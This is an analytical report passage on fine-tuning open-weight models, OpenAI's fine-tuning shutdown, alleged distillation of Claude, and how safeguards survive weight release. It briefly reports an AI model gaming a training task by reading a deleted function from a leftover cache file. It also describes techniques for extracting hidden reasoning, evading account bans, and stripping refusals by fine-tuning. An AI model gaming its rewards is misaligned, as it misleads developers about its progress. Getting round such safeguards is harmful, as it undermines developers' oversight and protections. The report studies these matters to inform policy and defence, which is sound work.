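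A persistent lag between open-weight and closed models doesn't show that users can't close the gap on their own tasks. If a law firm fine-tunes a model to check leases, a general index won't measure how well the model does that. Epoch's table does include some fine-tuned versions of other companies' models, though several have no overall score. Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, a version of Meta's Llama 2 70B from July 2023, scores 116.4, against 113.1 for Meta's own chat version. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Stability AI is not a typical user.

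Because open-weight developers trail closed ones, someone who fine-tunes the best open-weight model starts perhaps three to six months behind the public frontier. People with ordinary hardware start further back. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match frontier performance, so a home user might start as much as a year behind.

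## Whether users can close the gap by fine-tuning

Composer 2, a coding model launched in March 2026, offers a test of whether users can catch up with the best closed models by improving published weights. Cursor, an American company that sells an AI code editor, built it by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and measured the result against those closed models. Cursor had a strong motive because it competed with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). When reports emerged that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot congratulated the company in a statement that Willison quoted, and called the result "the open model ecosystem we love to support".

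### How Cursor trained Composer 2

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose an open-weight model to train further. Cursor tested Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on programming knowledge, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's private code. It ignored their scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those drastically. Kimi did best on programming knowledge, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek did better on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems.

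*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the model as a general-purpose agent that handles text and images. Moonshot released it already post-trained, so Cursor apparently started with a finished assistant and specialized it.

Cursor then resumed pretraining on data that was mostly code. It used passages of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then passages of up to 256,000 so that the model could work with long files, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether the extra pretraining was useful, Cursor gave three versions of a much smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards afterwards.

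Cursor then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks that resembled its customers' requests. It gave the model a codebase and a request, rewarded solutions that were correct, concise and well engineered, and added penalties for annoying habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Each attempt ran on its own virtual computer with the same kinds of tools as the real product, supported by a copy of Cursor's production servers. Supporters of open weights have this sort of local knowledge in mind, since Moonshot could not have trained a model inside Cursor's product.

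Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Cursor tested this by giving the model several attempts at each problem and counting a success if any of them worked. That score rose during training along with the average score, which suggests that the model also learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

### How much of the gap it closed

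Cursor tested Composer 2 on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The table's last column shows the share of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 that Composer 2 closed. The scores are percentages, and all come from Cursor's own software except Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gap to GPT-5.4 closed |
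|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 | 91% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 75% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 74% |

The gains look smaller when each developer's own software runs its model. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, only 0.7 points below Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, the developers reported 50.8 for Kimi and 75.1 for GPT-5.4, so Composer 2 closed about 45% of the gap. Part of what Composer 2 learned was evidently how to work with Cursor's tools, which helps Cursor's customers but isn't the same as matching frontier models at programming.

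CursorBench is the most favourable test for Composer 2 and also the hardest for outsiders to check. Its tasks are private, so no model can have seen them in training, and they are closer to ordinary work, with a median of 181 changed lines of code compared with 7 to 10 in two standard tests. But Cursor chose both the training tasks and the test tasks. A commenter in the forum thread *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence* noticed that the coding company Cognition also did well on its own benchmark, which placed Cursor's model quite differently from Cursor's chart. The commenter suspected that both companies were unintentionally overfitting because their training data and tests came from the same source.

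Judging by independent tests, Cursor's claim in March to have a frontier-level coding model was premature, but it was about right by May, when Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base as Composer 2. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) gave it 62 on an index of coding agents, behind only Claude Opus 4.7 with 66 and GPT-5.5 with 65, both at high-effort settings. Composer 2 had scored 48. The index averaged three tests, and nearly all of the improvement came from one of them, a set of hard software repairs of which Composer 2 solved 12% and Composer 2.5 solved 47%.

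Composer 2.5 was also far cheaper, at $0.07 a task, or $0.44 in the faster mode that Cursor uses by default, compared with $4.10 for Opus 4.7 and $4.82 for GPT-5.5. A company that runs thousands of coding tasks a day may value that saving more than the last three or four points.

### The computing behind the improvement

The argument for open weights assumes that improving a model is cheap compared with training one from scratch. The published figures allow a rough check. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for every weight and every token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text, when it was still Kimi K2, and then on about 15 trillion more of text and images. The base model therefore took roughly:

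6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion = 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's estimate is the same. Lee Robinson, who works at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, but Cursor's later figure for Composer 2.5 covers all of its computing, so Robinson's probably does too. If so, Cursor's own training took three times as much as the base:

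3 × 5.8 × 10²⁴ = 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own share at 85%, which is 5.7 times the base, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Cursor's work on Composer 2 would cost roughly $24 million on H100 chips. This assumes that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for large training runs, and costs $2 an hour, the price implied by the Allen Institute's own cost estimate. The work would take about 12 million chip-hours, nearly nine times what the institute used to train its larger Olmo 3 model from scratch. Cursor used newer chips and less precise arithmetic, which should lower the cost, but the estimate leaves out failed experiments and the virtual computers on which the model practised.

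In the most successful case, Composer 2.5, improving the model took far more computing than training the base. Training an equivalent base would have added only about 18% to Cursor's own computing. Cursor probably gained more from the time and expertise it didn't have to spend on pretraining than from the computing it saved.

The work also took skill. The report credits 54 people. In one part of the training, Cursor found that a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers made the run fail after roughly a hundred steps. For Composer 2.5, Cursor made practice tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once found a deleted function's description in a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor caught this with monitoring software, but a less experienced team might have rewarded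 the trick and believed that its model was improving.

Anyone may download Kimi K2.5 and try to improve it, but very few people could do what Cursor did. Even Cursor relied on another company, Fireworks AI, to run the model during reinforcement learning.

### Smaller budgets and narrower tasks

A few dollars can be enough when the task is narrow. In *s1* (early 2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems, mostly in mathematics. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at the same hourly rate, and less than a millionth of the computing that Composer 2 took. The model's score on the 30 questions of a 2024 American maths competition rose from about 27% to 57%, compared with 45% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

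The result is impressive but limited. It relied on distillation from a closed Google model, whose worked solutions the team had chosen from a pool of about 59,000. OpenAI had also already replaced o1-preview with o1, which scored 74% on the same questions.

Cognition built an even more specialized pair of models, called SWE-grep, that only find the relevant parts of a codebase. Cognition says they match frontier coding models at this task in a tenth of the time. A product can use a specialized model like this for one step and a stronger model for the rest, so users can benefit without closing the whole gap.

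Older research had found that cheap fine-tuning improves performance on particular tasks more than general ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought many of the models' answers were as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge and coding showed little improvement except on tasks that the training examples covered well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, tidy style much more than its ability. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from further imitation.

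Another 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, was more encouraging. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra pretraining would raise a model's score as much as a given technique did. If fine-tuning helps as much as ten times the training compute would, its "compute-equivalent gain" is ten. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above five, and some above twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

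Two differences help explain why Cursor still had to spend 300%. Davidson's figures describe gains on particular benchmarks and include techniques such as better prompts and access to tools. Probably more important, developers now make the easy improvements themselves before releasing a model. In 2023, a user could greatly improve a fairly raw model with a modest set of examples. Moonshot had already done extensive post-training on Kimi K2.5, so any remaining gains were harder for Cursor to get.

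Fine-tuning may get easier as AI systems learn to do it. PostTrainBench measures how well AI agents can post-train small models by themselves. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on it, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. Cursor already uses earlier versions of its Composer model to set up training environments for later ones. Such automation could help small teams with the engineering, but they would still need computing power and a reliable way to tell good answers from bad.

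### What GLM-5.3 shows about post-training

Cursor improved a general model at one kind of work. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a much broader success. Z.ai's model card attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, and the gains extend well beyond coding:

| Test | What it covers | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Tasks across many software tools | 59.9 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
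| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, as a rating | 1508 | 1769 | 1730 |

Z.ai closed roughly 80% or more of the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol on each of the first three tests and overtook it on the fourth. Artificial Analysis ran the fourth test, so that result is less likely to be biased in Z.ai's favor. If closed labs led mainly because of better pretraining, post-training alone should not have brought GLM-5.3 so close.

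A well-funded outsider could in principle have made many of the same improvements, but Z.ai knew what data the model had been trained on and what it had already tried in post-training, and it could return to unpublished versions of the model. It also had the software, practice tasks and staff that produced GLM-5.2. Cursor had to build or buy the equivalents, which most users can't do.

GLM-5.3 is therefore good evidence about how much ability post-training can add to published weights, but weak evidence that users will add it themselves. This difference matters more for the hope that many ordinary users will succeed than for misuse, where one skilled team is enough.

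### What happens to users' improvements

The hope that thousands of users will find improvements depends partly on how many try. Early in September 2026, shortly after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face listed 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which are copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware. People had downloaded the model about 410,000 times in a month. Users had only had a few days or weeks to fine-tune a model with 753 billion weights, and companies don't list their private versions. But nearly all the public effort at that point went into making the model easier to run, which helps with access without making it more capable.

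Composer 2.5 is available only inside Cursor's products, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the model's additional training data as undisclosed. Others therefore cannot build on Cursor's weights the way Cursor built on Moonshot's.

The methods spread more freely. Cursor published its training recipe and some of the low-level code that speeds up training, and another lab can use both. Supporters are probably right that users with specialised knowledge will find improvements the original developer missed. But the improvements that reach everyone are mostly ideas, and developers with large budgets, including the closed labs, are best able to use them.

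Users also fine-tune open models for reasons other than closing the capability gap. Cognition built its coding model SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7, and said that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of a set of tasks that other models refuse because of human-rights concerns. Cognition trained its version to be more trustworthy. Having the weights lets an American company use a strong Chinese model and change some of its behaviour.

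### Catching up and keeping up

SWE-1.7 also shows how quickly a newer model can overtake a successful fine-tune. On Cognition's own test of whether code is good enough to merge into a real project, SWE-1.7 scored 54.6, only about two points behind GPT-5.5. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which scored 58.2 on the same test without any training by Cognition, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9.

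Later general open-weight models also scored higher than Composer 2.5 on an older software-repair test that Vals AI has since archived. Composer solved 79.6% of the tasks. GLM-5.2, which came out a month later, solved 82.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B solved 86% with about a fortieth as many weights as Composer. The comparison isn't exact because Vals AI ran Composer in Cursor's software and the other two in a simpler program. Still, a user who had waited for them would have done at least as well on this test without paying for any training.

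A company can fine-tune the new base too, without starting over completely. Cursor's practice tasks and testing software would work with K3 as well as with K2.5. But the company has to pay for computing again each time, and more training doesn't always produce a better product. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* found that scores kept rising with further reinforcement learning, although Cognition's engineers saw the model overthink problems and check its work too often.

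Companies that fine-tune open models also keep using closed ones. In Anthropic's promotional piece *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who runs research at Cognition, says Fable 5 is the first Claude model he would trust to work unattended overnight. Anthropic chose the customer and the quote, so this is thin evidence about which model is best, but it suggests that Cognition still needs a frontier model for long jobs despite its success with fine-tuning.

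Cursor stopped relying on other people's base models. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computing. In June SpaceX bought the company, and Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the new model would have 1.5 trillion weights and would not be limited to coding (智东西, 2026, *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”*). SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, on about 9 July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). By the end of November the Cursor product was called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

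Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 seems to have let Cursor, which had no base model of its own, build a competitive product within months, and that success then gave it other options. Its experience therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning open weights is a dead end. Still, Cursor decided that it needed its own base model to improve further, and it needed a much richer partner to train one.

A well-funded company can therefore close the gap by fine-tuning in one field, for a while. No user has yet matched the frontier across general abilities this way. Z.ai came close, but it was improving its own model. For individuals, the evidence covers only much narrower tasks.

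How much the gap matters depends on what the user needs. Cursor sells to programmers who can switch to a rival whenever a better model appears, so it has to keep up. A clinic that wants to sort referral letters only needs a model that its doctors consider safe and useful. Once a fine-tuned model meets that standard, the clinic can keep running it on its own machines for years, however much frontier models improve.

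## How closed labs respond to fine-tuning and distillation

Cursor could retrain Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot had published the weights. The developer of a closed model decides whether customers may train it, and can try to stop rivals from training on its answers. In 2026 OpenAI began shutting down its fine-tuning service, and Anthropic worked hard to block distillation.

### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

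OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples without receiving the weights. An insurer could use this to get claims summarised in its own format without explaining the format in every prompt. OpenAI screened the examples with automatic filters, then tested the finished model to see whether it still refused harmful requests. The second check matters because examples that look harmless one by one can together weaken a model's refusals.

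OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down its fine-tuning API and platform, and has already shut out new and inactive customers. OpenAI says the rest can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said customers could train only the GPT-4.1 models on examples, and o4-mini by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1. OpenAI will retire the other GPT-4.1 models and their fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027, so a company that trains one on the last possible day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to sell it dedicated capacity.

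OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It wrote that models like GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better than earlier ones, that good prompts are now cheaper and faster than training, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Laurie Voss of the software company Arize told Sawers that most engineers improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead of training it, though a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition train models more than ever.

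This is plausible, but OpenAI had helped reduce the demand. GPT-4.1 was more than a year old by then, so customers had to choose between a fine-tuned old model and an unmodified new one. Their choice doesn't show that nobody would have paid to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

Nothing OpenAI has said publicly suggests that safety or competition was the motive. A company worried about immediate danger would be unlikely to let existing customers keep training for eight months. Competition doesn't explain the decision well either, because customers could never take their fine-tuned models elsewhere, and those who still want to train one now have a reason to switch to open weights. A developer in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI had no computing power to spare, which is plausible.

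As of late May, the other large closed labs had not done the same. Sawers reported that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud service Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

### How distillation works

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so anyone who can send enough requests can attempt it. A typical project has four steps:

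1. The student's developer collects prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as fixing faulty programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws away bad answers, for instance programs that fail their tests.
4. It fine-tunes the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student's reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts.

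Distillation saves computing because the student doesn't have to discover good solutions by itself. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of programming task once in 200 attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens (the numbers are invented). In reinforcement learning, it would have to write this much, on average, to find one correct solution:

200 × 20,000 = 4 million tokens

A teacher that succeeds half the time needs only two attempts:

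2 × 20,000 = 40,000 tokens

The student model's developer needs only a hundredth of the tokens to get its example, and the teacher model's developer has already paid for the research on how to train a model that good.

Distillation requires a strong base model, since a few million answers from a closed model can't replace pretraining on trillions of tokens. The distilled model also learns mainly what the prompts cover. Research from 2023 on imitating ChatGPT found that models trained on its answers picked up its style much more readily than its ability, though developers now have better base models and can check answers automatically.

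A model learns less from a correct answer to a hard problem than from the reasoning that led to it, so closed labs often hide or encrypt that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

Labs also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

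### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. It made a larger accusation in June, in a letter to two senators reported by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The letter alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in a campaign between 22 April and 5 June.

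| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and long, multi-step tasks |

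The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than one busy programmer might send. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts, shared payment methods or synchronised timing. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It also caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

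Other American organisations have made similar accusations. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, and Google described one that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies added Z.ai and StepFun to Anthropic's four, and accused Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. The agencies said the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse the government of directing them.

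Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. In July China's commerce ministry responded that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times.

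The ministry also pointed out how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, apparently to suggest that there was too little time for copying. That is a fair point about the newest models, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, which was offline for nearly three weeks of that time. But it doesn't rule out training on the answers of older Claude models, which Anthropic alleged in February.

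Outsiders can't check most of this because the account records are private, and the accusers have an interest in the outcome. Still, several American companies and three agencies have described similar methods. Large-scale distillation probably took place, though the exact numbers and each company's share are less certain.

### Terms, account checks and weaker answers

The oldest defence is contractual. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, and it doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers get round both rules. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on its programmes for students, security researchers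 and start-ups, because the networks exploited those most.

Fable 5 passes requests suspected of distillation to an older model, and in June Anthropic applied a related safeguard to people who wanted help building advanced AI. At first, Fable 5 was set to give them less effective help without telling them, as the model's 319-page safety document disclosed. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent users (quoted in Willison, 2026).

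Three months later, the American agencies recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This could spoil a rival's training data without prompting it to open new accounts. But The Next Web objects that customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic had just apologised for much the same problem.

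Anthropic has also made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Its API encrypts the reasoning it returns, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers found they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. The API now rejects a request if the earlier part has changed, unless the customer agrees to have the reasoning removed. The rule first covered accounts opened since 31 August, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and now covers every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. It also inconveniences honest developers, who often shorten old messages to save money.

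*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by October, Anthropic said its measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic also said its detection system had a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The share of flagged accounts that are honest also depends on how rare distillers are. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a distiller, and the system checked each account once and caught every distiller, a rate of 0.1% would flag about one honest customer for each distiller. Anthropic acknowledged that legitimate users might face some disruption, and warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other providers and cloud companies adopted similar defences.

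### Safety and commercial motives

Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety risk because a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without the safeguards. If a distiller collects only useful answers, the training data contains no refusals, and if the student's developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The risk is real, but a distilled model doesn't have to lack safeguards, because its developer can train it to refuse, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3.

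The commercial argument is that a rival that can cheaply copy a model's skills can undercut its price. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported in June that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at $1 trillion. Jay Ritter, an expert on such listings, thought investors would worry mostly about future profits if Chinese labs could copy Claude. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook was less concerned, because large American companies did not yet trust Chinese models.

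The countermeasures fit both commercial and safety motives. Coding was a main target in most of the alleged campaigns, and it is valuable to Anthropic's business. But programming skill is also closely related to hacking skill, so a company worried only about safety would want to protect it too. Anthropic justified restricting help with advanced AI development by citing its ban on building competing systems, which is plainly commercial, and the need to preserve the American lead over foreign adversaries. Commercial interest alone would probably have led Anthropic to adopt most of these defences, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

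### How much of open models' progress distillation explains

Estimates of how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation range from almost none to most of it, and nobody independent has measured it. Anthropic says the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The American agencies went further, calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. Lambert, who follows open models closely, thinks distillation helps Chinese labs but doesn't explain their success.

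Even those who accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models say that distillation does not fully close the gap. Amodei wrote in his July post for Anthropic that it could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that models distilled in secret "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. But the gap was only a few months, so distillation could still account for much of the catching up even if Amodei is right.

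The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them, because one good set of reasoning examples may improve a model more than a million routine answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than Alibaba's 28.8 million, but in s1, training on 1,000 well-chosen solutions greatly improved a model's maths.

Better defences against distillation provide a rough test of how much other labs depend on it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.ai had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights. An unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.ai had been relying on American models for something it couldn't quickly replace.

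The same week, however, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out on 4 November, two months after Anthropic began tightening its API, and was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been. Both companies may have collected their training data before the defences became effective, so a slowdown might not show until 2027. Even then it would be hard to attribute to the defences, because an American rule in force since 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

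GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate a developer's skill from copying. Z.ai attributed all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage where a developer would use distilled answers. If the agencies are right about Z.ai, some of those gains came from closed models and some from its own work, in unknown proportions. To measure each share, Z.ai would have to train the same base model with and without the outside answers and publish the comparison.

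If closed labs succeed in blocking distillation, they will slow down some small teams that use open weights, as well as the Chinese labs. A small team rarely has the money to train a model by reinforcement learning on millions of attempts, so answers from a stronger model are often its best source of training data.

### The dispute over remedies

American officials describe industrial-scale distillation as a kind of theft. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess such attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House issued Kratsios's memorandum the next day. By July, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was saying his agency saw Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual-property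 theft, Axios reported.

Microsoft's copy of the industry's July letter on open weights describes distillation as "a widely used technique" and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. It calls "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern but recommends targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than broad restrictions. Amodei also endorses targeted remedies, and OpenAI signed the letter although it has warned against distillation. The two sides therefore mostly agree about cases such as a company opening 25,000 fake accounts to distill a closed model.

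There is more room for disagreement when nobody has used a fake account. A university team that openly buys a few thousand answers and trains an open-weight model on them is doing technically the same thing as Alibaba allegedly did, on a tiny scale, and may still be breaking the seller's terms. A rule that treats all such training as theft would cover the university, while a rule against fraudulent accounts and evasion of regional bans would not. The narrower rule is better because it targets the conduct that causes most of the damage and leaves useful research alone.

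Existing law doesn't fit the problem well. Export controls cover chips and software, but a customer abroad who sends questions to Claude receives only answers. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Osmonbekov. Congress could change this, and one bill would extend the controls to some remote access through cloud services.

Supporters of open weights fear that measures against distillation will also restrict models that developers trained independently. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 shows how this might happen. It would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, as well as models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or compression. The ban would presumably cover an American product built on Kimi, as Composer 2 was, even if the original developer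 had approved and no one had distilled an American model. Zhou reported in mid-October that Washington had put no Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, and that the defence provision was still a proposal.

### Closed labs' own open-weight models

Some companies that sell closed models also publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. It reported that the larger one came close to o4-mini, a closed model from April of that year, on its main reasoning tests. By that comparison, the open model was nearly four months behind, and the gap widened when OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later.

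Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is also weaker than the company's proprietary Muse Spark. By December, both companies' open models presumably trailed the frontier by more than the 175 days that Raschka measured for Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

When a lab releases an open model weaker than its closed one, the release usually adds less marginal risk, which was OpenAI's reasoning for gpt-oss. It also costs the lab little revenue, because customers who need the best results still have to pay for the closed model. And it gives developers who might otherwise build on Qwen or Kimi an American alternative.

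The safety and commercial explanations would imply different decisions if a lab had an open model that passed its safety tests but was good enough to take customers from its paid service. A company guided only by safety would publish it. Muse Spark may be close to such a case, because Meta keeps the model proprietary but has promised to publish a version of it. If that version is much weaker than the one Meta keeps, the commercial explanation will look better unless Meta shows a specific danger in the full model.

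## Whether safeguards survive once users can change the weights

A lab that publishes a model weaker than its best one still has to consider how other people will modify it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Whether a safeguard survives release depends first on whether it runs on the developer's servers or is part of the weights. If it is part of the weights, its survival also depends on whether the model has a dangerous ability but was trained not to use it, or lacks the ability.

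### On the server or in the weights

Monitoring, filters and account bans work only while a developer or host controls access to the model, so people who run downloaded weights themselves can avoid them.

Someone who downloads GLM-5.3, for example, gets its trained refusals with the weights but can leave out Z.ai's request screening and monitoring. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai designed all of these layers to distinguish an attack from bug-fixing, teaching or an authorised security test. A copy without screening and monitoring relies on its refusals alone to make that distinction.

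A model trained to refuse a task still has the ability to do it, and further training can remove the refusal. If the developer instead kept the relevant knowledge out of the model, an attacker has to teach the model the subject or supply the information some other way.

### How easily refusals come off

According to AISI, anyone with a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modest amount of extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, while the model kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions.

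Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. A clinic that trains a model to sort referral letters could therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests without noticing. OpenAI's fine-tuning service checked customers' finished models for this problem, but a clinic that fine-tunes downloaded weights has to run the check itself.

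Some open models fail to refuse many dangerous requests even before anyone changes the weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that had a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser flaws and had no openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they come from prompting alone.

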